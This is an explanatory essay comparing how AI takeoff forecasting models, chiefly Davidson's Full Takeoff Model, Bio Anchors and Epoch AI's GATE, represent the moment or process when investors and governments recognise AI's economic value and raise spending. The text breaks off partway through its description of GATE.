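# How AI takeoff models represent the economic recognition of AI: one switch, a gradual response or different actors at different times

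## What recognition means in models of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period when AI systems go from being able to do a modest share of human work to being able to do all of it. Forecasters build models of takeoff to estimate when it will start and how long it will last. Some of these models track the resources that go into AI, mainly computer chips, research and money. Spending is hard to forecast because companies, investors and governments can decide within months that AI is worth far more than they had thought, and raise their budgets to match.

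Recognition is the point or process at which the people who control money see AI's economic value and raise spending on it. Tom Davidson calls it "wake-up" in his 2023 report on takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the Full Takeoff Model, the report's main simulation, recognition happens on one date and changes every spending growth rate at once. Other modellers have spending rise along with AI's value, and some expect different spenders to recognise that value at different times.

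### Why spending matters

Davidson starts with the computation used in training, in which a developer adjusts a model by running large amounts of data through it. Developers measure this computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so Davidson multiplies the computation by the efficiency of the algorithms and calls the product effective compute. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much from one FLOP as those of 2020 got from ten, a training run with the same number of FLOP has ten times as much effective compute in 2025 as in 2020.

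What matters most in his framework is the largest training run, the single most compute-intensive training of a model at a given date. Three quantities multiply to give its effective compute:

effective compute = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives

g(effective compute) = g(algorithm quality) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

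Here g is the continuous growth rate in S(t) = S(0)e^(gt), so g = 0.40 means a 49% rise in a year. Forecasters often prefer to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. One order of magnitude a year is a g of about 2.3, and the three terms can be added in either unit.

Spending contributed the most to growth in effective compute in the decade before Davidson wrote. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he estimates that the effective compute of the largest training run grew by about one order of magnitude a year: 0.5 from more spending, 0.4 from better algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper computation. He credits these numbers to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's regression in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from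 2009 to July 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56.

Growth of 0.5 a year means that spending roughly triples annually. At that pace, a $50 million training run becomes a $500 billion one after eight years, so spending can't keep growing that fast indefinitely. Davidson expects spending growth to speed up if "certain actors" wake up, and to slow once developers run into limits on budgets or on the number of AI chips in the world. On balance, he projects in his slides that spending's contribution will fall to about 0.3 during takeoff, while AI's help with research will increase the other two.

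The largest training run can grow partly by taking a larger share of the world's spending on computation. Davidson models spending on that run as the world total multiplied by the run's share. When he wrote, he thought the share could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude. Until the share reaches its ceiling, a developer can therefore scale up a training run very quickly without anyone building a new chip factory.

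Money also affects the other two terms by paying for research. Davidson fits a growth model to historical data, assuming that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. He finds that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while the figure for software is about 1.25 doublings. Because progress depends on cumulative spending, a sudden rise in annual research budgets takes years to show up fully in better chips. Recognition therefore increases the size of training runs faster than it improves hardware.

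### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, which includes a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak but not the purely physical labour. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task.

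Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% is too low, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% is too high, because AI may already have transformed the economy by then. Other writers define takeoff differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines it as the period from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

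To turn the definition into a number, Davidson needs to know how far apart the two levels of AI are. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If the effective compute of the largest run grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, then

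4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

The 0.5 is the average pace for all three terms together, about half that of the previous decade. One reason for the slower pace is that Davidson assumes the algorithms needed for full automation improve more slowly than those in the narrow fields where researchers have measured progress. The pace is about 0.7 a year while developers can still raise the largest run's share of the world's chips, and about 0.4 afterwards. A narrow gap therefore closes disproportionately fast, and he gets only two to three years for a gap of two orders of magnitude. The sum also leaves out the work that AI does on AI research. When Davidson adds that and some further bottlenecks, his best guess falls to about five years.

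### The puzzle that recognition is meant to solve

In 2022 companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI software and hardware. Davidson believed that AI well short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. For the 20% mark, he starts with world output of about $100 trillion. Roughly half of that goes to pay people for their work, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he compares this with about $100 billion a year of hardware research and about $20 billion of research on AI software. This total is larger than the tens of billions in his summary, but $10 trillion is still about eighty times greater.

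Davidson infers that the relevant people have yet to see what AI could be worth, and that spending will grow faster once they do. He says the money could come from AI companies reinvesting the revenue from their products, or from outside investors drawn in by impressive demonstrations. He models neither in detail and estimates only the overall rate of growth.

There are other possible explanations for the same gap. The $10 trillion figure is for a system that nobody had built in 2022. Davidson estimated that the AI of the time could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, based on market estimates between $10 billion and $100 billion. An investor who doubted that the stronger system would arrive soon had reason to hold back, even without overlooking anything. Investors might also have expected most of the gains to go to competitors and customers. And spending takes time to produce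 progress. Davidson points out that new talent may need years before it can contribute to cutting-edge work, especially in hardware, and that the supply chain for AI chips is immensely complex and hard to expand.

How spending rises depends on why it was low relative to AI's potential value. If people had not noticed that potential, a striking product could change many minds at once. If they doubted it, or were short of chips and engineers, spending should rise as the doubts and shortages ease, and there is no reason for that to happen on a particular date. The gap between spending and potential value is good evidence that spending had room to rise, but much weaker evidence that recognition would come in a single event.

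### The earlier treatment: Bio Anchors

Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, known as Bio Anchors, which has no recognition event. Cotra, who warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The result was a probability distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the date when developers could afford that much compute depends on progress in algorithms, the falling price of computation and the growing willingness to spend.

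Cotra fixed the path of spending in advance. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until the run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, in practice the United States, after which spending grows with the economy at 3% a year. The model represents this whole path with a single input, a doubling time of 2.5 years. Doubling every two years from $1 billion gives about $180 billion in 2040, close to the 1% ceiling, which was about $233 billion at 2021 US GDP.

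A doubling time of 2.5 years is only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of the pace of the preceding decade. Spending growth therefore slows in Bio Anchors as transformative AI approaches, whereas in Davidson's model it speeds up after recognition. Cotra accounted for incentives in the level of spending, working backwards from what companies would pay for a whole project if they had reason to build a transformative model. Her figure for 2025 was bold at the time. In 2022 she lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025, and in 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run so far had cost less than a tenth of that amount.

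Cotra spent relatively little time on this part of the model, according to the critique *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, yet the results depend heavily on it. Hadshar put forecasts from a 2022 tournament into the same model. The participants included superforecasters, who have strong track records in forecasting. Their median answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Several inputs changed at once, but Hadshar names the spending doubling time as the biggest single cause of the fall. The superforecasters also underestimated near-term spending. Their median for the costliest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which Epoch AI's estimates had passed by 2023.

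Davidson kept the structure of Bio Anchors but changed the spending path, so that after recognition, spending on the largest training run keeps growing quickly until it reaches about 1% of world output. He estimates that this change alone brings full automation forward by about two years, and that AI's contribution to research and economic growth before full automation brings it forward by about six.

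### Step or slope, one spender or many, trigger or incentive

Disagreements about recognition often conflate how spending rises over time, how many actors are spending, and why they spend more. A modeller can decide each one separately.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the growth rate of spending steps up from g₁ to a higher rate g₂ at a date T. The amount spent does not jump at T, so a graph of spending shows only a bend. Davidson also considers a jump in the amount plausible, in which annual research spending might more than double at once and then grow more slowly. A third possibility is that the growth rate rises gradually over several years. Scott Alexander, reviewing Davidson's work on his blog Astral Codex Ten, called the single wake-up time "a modeling decision made for the sake of convenience". He thought real recognition was gradual and had already begun. With only a few annual figures,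 a sudden change in the growth rate is hard to distinguish from a gradual one.

The number of spenders matters because different groups fund the different terms of the effective-compute identity. An AI company and its backers pay for the largest training run, while chip designers and manufacturers pay for much of the research that lowers the price of computation. In Davidson's model they all respond on the same date, and when he runs thousands of simulations with varied inputs, he makes spending growth in the different areas strongly correlated. Ownership of AI chips is now fairly dispersed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on how quickly buyers put new chips to work, and that Google and Meta together own around a third. Companies with such different businesses could easily reach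 the same conclusion about AI in different years.

In Davidson's model, recognition begins once AI can automate a few per cent of tasks. He says he does not model what investors stand to gain, and calls his treatment of investment "hacky". Epoch AI's GATE model instead derives spending from the goals of those who spend, which economists call endogenous investment. Bio Anchors has no trigger and does not derive spending, but uses a trend that Cotra chose.

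The answers combine in more ways than the usual contrast between a sudden wake-up and a gradual one suggests.

| Model or case | Shape of the rise | Who spends | Why spending rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Steady growth up to a ceiling | Whoever pays for the largest run | A trend chosen in advance |
| Full Takeoff Model | Step in growth rates | All spenders, on one date | Trigger |
| Continuous response by one investor | Slope | One | Incentives |
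| Staggered triggers | A step for each spender, a slope in total | Many | Triggers |
| One investor facing a minimum useful outlay | Step | One | Incentives |

Total spending can rise gradually even if each company raises its budget in a single step. Suppose ten companies have equal budgets, and each doubles its budget once AI passes that company's own threshold. If AI passes one company's threshold each year, total spending takes ten years to double, and its annual growth falls from 10% to about 5%.

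Spending can jump even if the modeller writes no trigger into the model. Suppose a single investor cares only about profit, and a training run is useless unless it costs at least $10 billion. If the expected return rises gradually from $8 billion to $12 billion over several years, the investor spends nothing until it passes $10 billion, then spends the full $10 billion. A sudden jump in spending is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone weighed the returns. A smooth total is evidence against one shared date, but individual companies may still have triggers.

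## The case for one switch: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model has a single rule for the economic recognition of AI. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, every kind of AI spending starts to grow at a new rate. Davidson chooses the threshold and the new rates, and the simulation determines when AI crosses the threshold.

He presents the model in a summary published by Open Philanthropy and in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the reasoning behind each number. The two differ in places. Figures here come from the summary unless attributed to the full report.

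### How the switch works

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide, sets out three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation. The formulas allow for bottlenecks, so a huge amount of AI work on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of human work on the others. The simulation runs in small time steps, and each step goes roughly as follows.

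1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Convert that number into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them.
3. Check that there is enough computing power to automate those tasks. There nearly always is.
4. If AI can automate at least 6% of tasks, use the faster growth rates for spending. If not, use the slower ones.
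5. Work out economic output and research progress, which supply the inputs to the next step.

Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, so AI at the 6% threshold could add about $3 trillion. He leaves out any delay between developing AI and using it, so recognition depends on what AI could do, not on what customers pay for it. He calls 6% his current best guess in the main text, but a footnote in his summary gives the threshold as 3%, which would bring forward recognition and everything that follows from it.

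| What grows | Rate before recognition | Rate after recognition | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research spending | about 4% a year | about 17% | 1% of world output |
| Software research spending | about 20% | about 25% | a fixed share of world output |
| World spending on chips | 6% to 18% (recent chip revenue, full report) | about 22% | 10% of world output (full report) |
| Largest run's share of the world's computation | about 55% until 2030, then none (from the full report) | about threefold a year | about 10% |
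| Share of effective compute given to AI research | no rapid rise | rapid rise | about 20% for software research |

These are continuous growth rates. At 17%, spending on hardware research doubles about every four years, compared with every 17 years at 4%. Spending on software research was already growing quickly, and its doubling time falls only from about three and a half years to just under three.

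The 55% follows from two figures in Davidson's report, though he doesn't state it. He expects the cost of the largest run to rise about 400-fold by 2030, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's AI computation grows about fivefold, so the run's share of that computation would grow about 80-fold in eight years without any recognition. After 2030, he holds the share constant until recognition comes.

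Davidson's figures for how fast the share rises after recognition are inconsistent. His summary pairs a threefold annual rise with a growth rate of 72%, but a continuous rate of 72% only slightly more than doubles the share each year. The full report gives 75% in one place and 110%, which does triple the share, in another. His takeoff arithmetic allows about three years for the share to rise tenfold, which fits 72%.

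Most of the caps have little effect on the results. The largest training run can cost at most about 1% of world output, because at most 10% of output can go to computation and at most 10% of that computation to one run. Davidson says the simulation usually reaches full automation before training runs get that expensive. Spending on hardware research is capped at 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in the full report. Starting from the $80 billion that the industry spent in 2022, growth of 17% a year would take about 15 years to reach even the lower cap, and his best-guess takeoff lasts only five. The exception is the 10% cap on the largest run's share of computation, which training runs can hit within a few years.

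### How big the step is

Spending on the largest training run speeds up less after recognition than the term "wake-up" suggests. With the 72% figure, this spending grows by about 94% a year, including 22% from growth in world spending on chips. Davidson expected about 75% in the 2020s without recognition, and Epoch AI's trend for 2009 to 2022 was faster than either, at about 113% a year. So recognition mainly reduces the slowdown that Davidson would otherwise have expected. If the share actually triples each year, the total is about 132%, slightly above the old trend. Either way, growth falls back to about 22% once the share reaches its cap.

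After recognition, spending also grows for reasons other than the switch. Davidson sets spending on the largest training run as a share of world output, so if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, that spending grows four percentage points faster. AI that does research also increases the research effort without a bigger budget. If people double the money going into hardware research and AI doubles the research done per dollar, the total effort quadruples.

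In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that for hardware and software progress, this help from AI begins to rival the rise in human investment when AI has automated about 25% of tasks. For spending on computation, the figure is about 45%. Bottlenecks would push both figures somewhat higher. Between 6% and roughly 25%, therefore, most of the acceleration comes from the faster growth in investment that follows recognition.

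### The argument for a single event

Davidson starts from the gap between what AI could be worth and what people spend on it. In the full report he puts the market for AI chips at about $20 billion, research specific to AI chips at a few billion, and spending on software workers for leading AI systems at $10 billion to $100 billion. He expects the people in charge to see AI's potential by the time it produces tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. With so much room for growth, he expects them to raise spending as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

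Spending on AI training and spending on chip research could also plausibly rise together. Davidson points out that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run would find it worth spending $500 billion on research to double FLOP per dollar. The semiconductor industry's entire research budget was about $70 billion. Once the companies that train AI recognize its economic value, chip designers therefore have a reason to spend more, even if they have no view of their own about AI. They could still take a year or two to respond.

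#### Chip supply as the limit

Davidson's second argument is that after recognition, buyers will want more chips than anyone can make, so the world's stock of computation will depend on how fast companies can design and manufacture them. If he's right, a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how much each buyer would pay. Two growth rates are then a reasonable way to represent the shift from growth limited by budgets to growth limited by chip production.

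To estimate the later rate, he looks at industries that have grown quickly under heavy demand:

- Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021.
- Munitions production in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. He expects chips to be harder, since their supply chain is more complicated and manufacturers can't refit ordinary factories to make them.
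- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow by 14% to 35% a year.

He narrows each of these to a range he finds believable, averages the midpoints and gets about 22%. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%.

The argument works well for the total number of chips but much less well for who gets them. The largest training run's share of the world's computation depends on how much one developer will pay to outbid the others, and on whether its engineers can make so many chips work together. In the full report, Davidson imagines a single company buying most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and making the largest run 100 times bigger. To predict such a jump, a forecaster needs to know what that company believes about AI.

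Investment in chip factories also depends on recognition, because a new factory takes years to build and a chipmaker has to believe in the demand before it arrives. If TSMC were cautious, AI developers could decide to buy every chip it made and the supply could still grow by less than 22% a year for a long time afterwards. Davidson's model includes some delays in getting new chips into production, but growth in chip spending speeds up at the same moment as everything else.

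#### Recognition before takeoff

Davidson thinks recognition will very likely come before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, the point where takeoff begins. In the full report, he reasons that if AI did 20% of the work, people could concentrate on the other 80%, so each remaining task would have a quarter more workers (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25). World output would eventually rise by a quarter, or about $20 trillion a year. His summary gives $10 trillion, but governments and large companies could hardly miss either amount.

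If recognition is over before takeoff begins, all of takeoff happens at the growth rates that follow recognition. Whether people recognised AI's value in one month or over five years would then affect when takeoff began more than how long it lasted. That is a good reason to keep recognition simple in a model built to estimate the length of takeoff, but a weaker one for forecasting dates, which many readers also want from the model.

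Early recognition can lengthen takeoff in one way, by using up some of the easiest growth beforehand. Davidson expected that by 2030 developers would be able to raise the largest training run's share of the world's computation by only one or two orders of magnitude, down from three or four. If they reach the cap on that share before AI can automate 20% of tasks, they can no longer speed up takeoff by using more of the world's existing chips. Davidson calls scaling up early a "sure-fire way" to avoid the fastest kind of takeoff. But he warns in a footnote that larger runs today might themselves cause recognition and bring full automation forward by many years.

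#### Simplicity

Modeling the economic recognition of AI as a single event requires only a threshold and a pair of growth rates for each kind of spending. Anyone can change these numbers in the online version of the model and see the effect. A theory of how each company and government decides what to spend would require many more inputs, most of them guesses.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis gives some support to this choice. He moved each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, then ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. His summary for Open Philanthropy lists the top seven, starting with the compute needed for full automation, followed by the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Neither the recognition threshold nor the growth rates of spending are on the list.

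This is reassuring about the particular numbers he chose. But every run in the analysis had one switch that changed everything on the same date, so the ranking doesn't show how much the results would differ if spending rose gradually or if different spenders moved at different times. The results also vary between versions of the model. The summary gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years and full automation in 2043, and the *Description* gives 3.6 years and 2045.

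### Davidson's reservations

Davidson describes his growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For hardware research, the data include American defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966 but from a small base. Research spending at Nvidia and at ASML, which makes machines that print advanced chips, grew 17% to 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. A rate of 17% fits these examples, though he considers anything from 8% to 35% possible. He also worries that it was too cautious to leave out a one-off jump in research budgets.

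The software figures are less reliable. Davidson takes them from a dissertation by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, who counted authors of research papers in three fields. After adjustments for pay and inflation, research effort from 2012 to 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in the study of graphs. Davidson suspects the real numbers are lower and uses the 20% figure. But today's chatbots came from language processing, and if its 36% is right, software research was growing faster before recognition than the 25% a year Davidson assumes for the period after it.

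His $80 billion figure for hardware research also covers the whole semiconductor industry, and most of that money had little to do with AI. He acknowledges that a narrower measure would start lower and would probably have grown faster in recent years. Chip companies could therefore be far along in recognizing AI's economic potential in their AI divisions while the industry's total research spending still grew at the old rate.

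#### Who wakes up

According to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the "key actors" who wake up are the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. Davidson has them all wake up on the same date. He explains why each would eventually want to spend more, but gives no evidence that they would all decide to at once. The head of a technology company can approve a new data centre in weeks if investors will pay for it. A military usually has to wait for a legislature to approve the money, and it may care more about what rival countries are doing than about revenue.

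Davidson also writes that governments, chip manufacturers and investors already know AI is strategically important but act as if its potential were much smaller than it is. This suggests that recognition is a matter of degree. People who already know AI matters could revise their estimates in several small steps as they see better products.

In a footnote to his summary, Davidson says the correlations in his simulations, including those between different kinds of spending, are probably too strong, which makes very fast and very slow takeoffs too common. He adds that his method also keeps every input within the range he set for it, which makes those extremes less common.

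#### Profit

Replying to a reader's questions about the report, Davidson called the lack of a model of firms' profit incentives "a significant weakness". The omission matters because the people who pay to develop AI may not receive much of its value. Suppose AI at the threshold adds $3 trillion a year to world output. If its developers kept 20% of that, they would earn $600 billion a year and could pay for enormous training runs. If competition forced prices down until they kept only 1%, they would earn $30 billion. Davidson says that if AI companies struggle to capture the value they create, they might be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many actors have woken up. Takeoff would then be slower than in his model, even if everyone recognised AI's economic potential.

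This reservation weakens the case for one switch more than any of his others. The argument from chip supply assumes that buyers can pay for every chip that factories produce. If developers run out of money first, their spending will depend on their revenue and their investors' confidence, and a forecaster has to model both.

### The 2025 update

In early 2025, a forecaster re-ran the model with newer data after discussions with Davidson, Ashwin Acharya and others. The update moved full automation from about 2040 in the online version to around 2030, and put recognition by most of society in 2026.

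Two changes account for the difference. The first was faster growth in effective compute. Epoch AI had found that the physical computation used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together these gave growth of about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the online model. This change alone brought full automation forward to late 2034.

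The forecaster also changed the starting point, judging that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. These systems had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. On Davidson's curve, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1% of them, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone gave full automation in 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. The headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios ranging from 2026 (aggressive) to 2035 (conservative).

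The evidence for the 2.5% is thin. The forecaster, who admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data, relied on interviews with researchers and on tests in which AI systems matched skilled people on research tasks lasting from half an hour to a few hours. The scenario dates come from spreadsheets rather than the full simulation. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, and they assume that growth in training compute gradually slows as data centres become more expensive.

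#### What the update does to the switch

To match the recent data, the forecaster had to raise the growth rates before recognition. In hardware research, the growth rate for people and equipment is now the same before and after recognition. In software research, the update has inputs growing 2.4-fold a year, which at Davidson's estimated returns produces the threefold yearly gain in algorithms (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). That input growth is a continuous rate of about 88%, more than three times the 25% that Davidson expected after recognition.

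The forecaster inferred the 2.4-fold figure from progress in algorithms rather than measuring budgets directly, and the inputs include computation for experiments as well as researchers. If the figure is even roughly right, AI companies were raising their research effort well before the model's threshold, and faster than Davidson expected them to after it. That fits poorly with the idea that a single event starts the rapid growth.

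The later growth rate of chip spending mattered little. When the forecaster raised the growth in chip spending's share of world output from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff was only about four months faster. When developers are this close to full automation, new chip factories have little time to make a difference.

#### How its predictions have held up

By October 2026, the dates for several of the update's predictions have passed or nearly passed. It predicted that revenue at the leading AI companies would rise three- to tenfold during 2025. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, just inside that range.

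In the central scenario, AI is also able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the figure covers only one company, which used its own models to make the ratings, and leading work under human supervision is different from automating it.

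The forecaster also predicted that in 2026 certain industries would see mass layoffs that employers attribute directly to AI, which looks doubtful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in their August 2026 update on AI and employment, although employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The forecaster had warned that regulation and public opposition might slow layoffs.

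The most important prediction here is that economic recognition of AI would come in 2026, with a surge of investment in semiconductors, energy and AI companies. The forecaster set the bar for recognition at trillions of dollars across the whole AI supply chain, and said that the hundreds of billions announced by early 2025 fell short of it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, which is up 77% but still below that bar.

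Davidson admits that it will be hard in practice to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform, so nobody can say whether AI has passed the 6% threshold. The forecaster has since conceded that the data centres for leading AI systems will very likely cost more than the scenarios assumed, including the figure of about $10 billion for those of 2027. Spending exceeded the update's forecast before the date when the switch was supposed to accelerate it.

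## The case for a continuous response to value

A model can avoid the difficulties of a single switch by letting spending rise with AI's value. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the growing economic impact attracts investment, and the investment pays for better AI. His simulation replaces the investment step with a threshold, but a continuous-response model keeps that step.

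Modellers who use a continuous response have to decide which value spending responds to. Spending can follow what AI already earns, with developers reinvesting their sales and lenders and shareholders putting in more as those sales grow. It can also follow what people expect AI to earn later, in which case investment may come years before the sales. Neither version has a threshold, but their spending paths are very different.

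### Spending that follows revenue

The simplest rule fits on one line:

S(t) = m × R(t)

Here S is a developer's annual spending on AI, R is its annual revenue and m is a fixed multiple. The multiple is the sum of what the developer keeps from each dollar of sales after paying to serve customers and what outsiders add for each dollar of sales. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar and raises another $1.60 from lenders and shareholders. Its multiple is 2, so with revenue of $5 billion it spends $10 billion. If revenue triples in each of the next two years, spending rises to $30 billion and then $90 billion. If revenue then grows by only 50%, spending also grows by 50%, to $135 billion.

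This example has no date when anyone wakes up to AI's value. Spending growth can fall as easily as it rises, whereas in Davidson's model the faster growth rates continue until spending reaches a cap.

The rule also needs an account of why revenue grows. Part of the answer is that spending buys effective compute, which makes better products. Suppose that each order of magnitude of effective compute raises revenue by a orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training run follows the same rule as other spending. Effective compute grows through spending and through efficiency, meaning better algorithms and more FLOP per dollar. So

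g(spending) = a × [g(spending) + g(efficiency)]

which rearranges to

g(spending) = a × g(efficiency) ÷ (1 − a)

In Davidson's slides, efficiency grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. With a = 0.5, spending grows at the same rate, roughly tripling each year. With a = 0.8, it grows a hundredfold each year. If a is 1 or more, there is no steady growth rate, and spending accelerates until money or chips run out. A rule with no trigger can therefore accelerate spending at least as sharply as Davidson's switch. In practice, revenue arrives some months after a new model, which slows the loop.

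The rule works badly for the early years of an industry. It implies that a developer with no revenue would spend nothing, yet developers paid for large training runs before they had much to sell, because their backers expected later sales. The multiple must therefore have started very high and then fallen. Even for a mature company, the $1.60 from outsiders depends on what they think the company will earn. A rule based only on past sales leaves out the people who supply most of the money in the example.

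#### Revenue as a measure of capability

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses revenue for a different purpose, to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three forecasting methods relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that curve, guess how much the leading company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, and read off the date.

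The index is rising by about 15 points a year, so the historical fit implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold.

The method estimates capability from revenue and does not model how revenue affects spending. The fit is still useful evidence for the first half of the loop, because revenue rises smoothly as AI improves, with no sign of a threshold.

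The fit also gives a rough value for a. The forecasters assume that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a constant number of points to the index. If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as Epoch AI's earlier estimates imply, it grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude. Sixfold revenue growth is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so a is about 0.7. The formula above then gives spending growth of roughly fifteen- to twentyfold a year. Tenfold revenue growth would put a above 0.9 and spending growth above a millionfold a year, which is absurd.

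Actual spending has grown far more slowly, so something in the rule is wrong. The computation used in leading training runs has risen four- to fivefold a year, and spending on them must have risen by less because computation was also getting cheaper. Developers may be letting the multiple fall as revenue catches up with their ambitions, or they may be unable to buy enough chips. Much of the revenue growth also probably has little to do with capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that their method ignores changes in profit margins and in how much computing power developers devote to serving customers. Revenue can also grow when new customers sign up for a model that hasn't improved.

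Readers raised further objections on the AI Futures Project's blog. One pointed out that if several companies have similar models, competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become. Another trusted the revenue method least, because much of the AI revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and from computing deals that the seller helps to finance. This second objection especially weakens the reinvestment rule. If a supplier lends a customer the money to buy its products, some of the supplier's reported revenue is really investment, and a model that multiplies revenue to get investment counts it twice.

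The AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using three measures: AI revenue, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs by judgement and admit that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They give the most weight to the programmers' speed-up, partly because it's less clear how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

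### Spending that follows expected value: GATE

Epoch AI built a detailed model of the forward-looking version, called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an economy in which one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes every investment decision for the whole world. This economy has no companies, lenders or market prices.

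Each year the planner divides world output among five uses: consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as machines and buildings. The planner also decides how much computing power goes to training AI and how much to running it. The aim is to make the following sum as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, and β is a discount rate, which Epoch AI sets at 5% a year by default. η controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar counts for about 37% as much when it goes to someone who consumes twice as much. A planner who expects AI to make future households very rich therefore has a reason to let present households keep some of their income.

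#### From computing power to output

GATE follows Davidson in tying the share of tasks that AI can automate to the effective compute of the largest training run. Below a starting level C₀, the share stays at its initial value f₀. Between C₀ and the level T needed for full automation, it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute:
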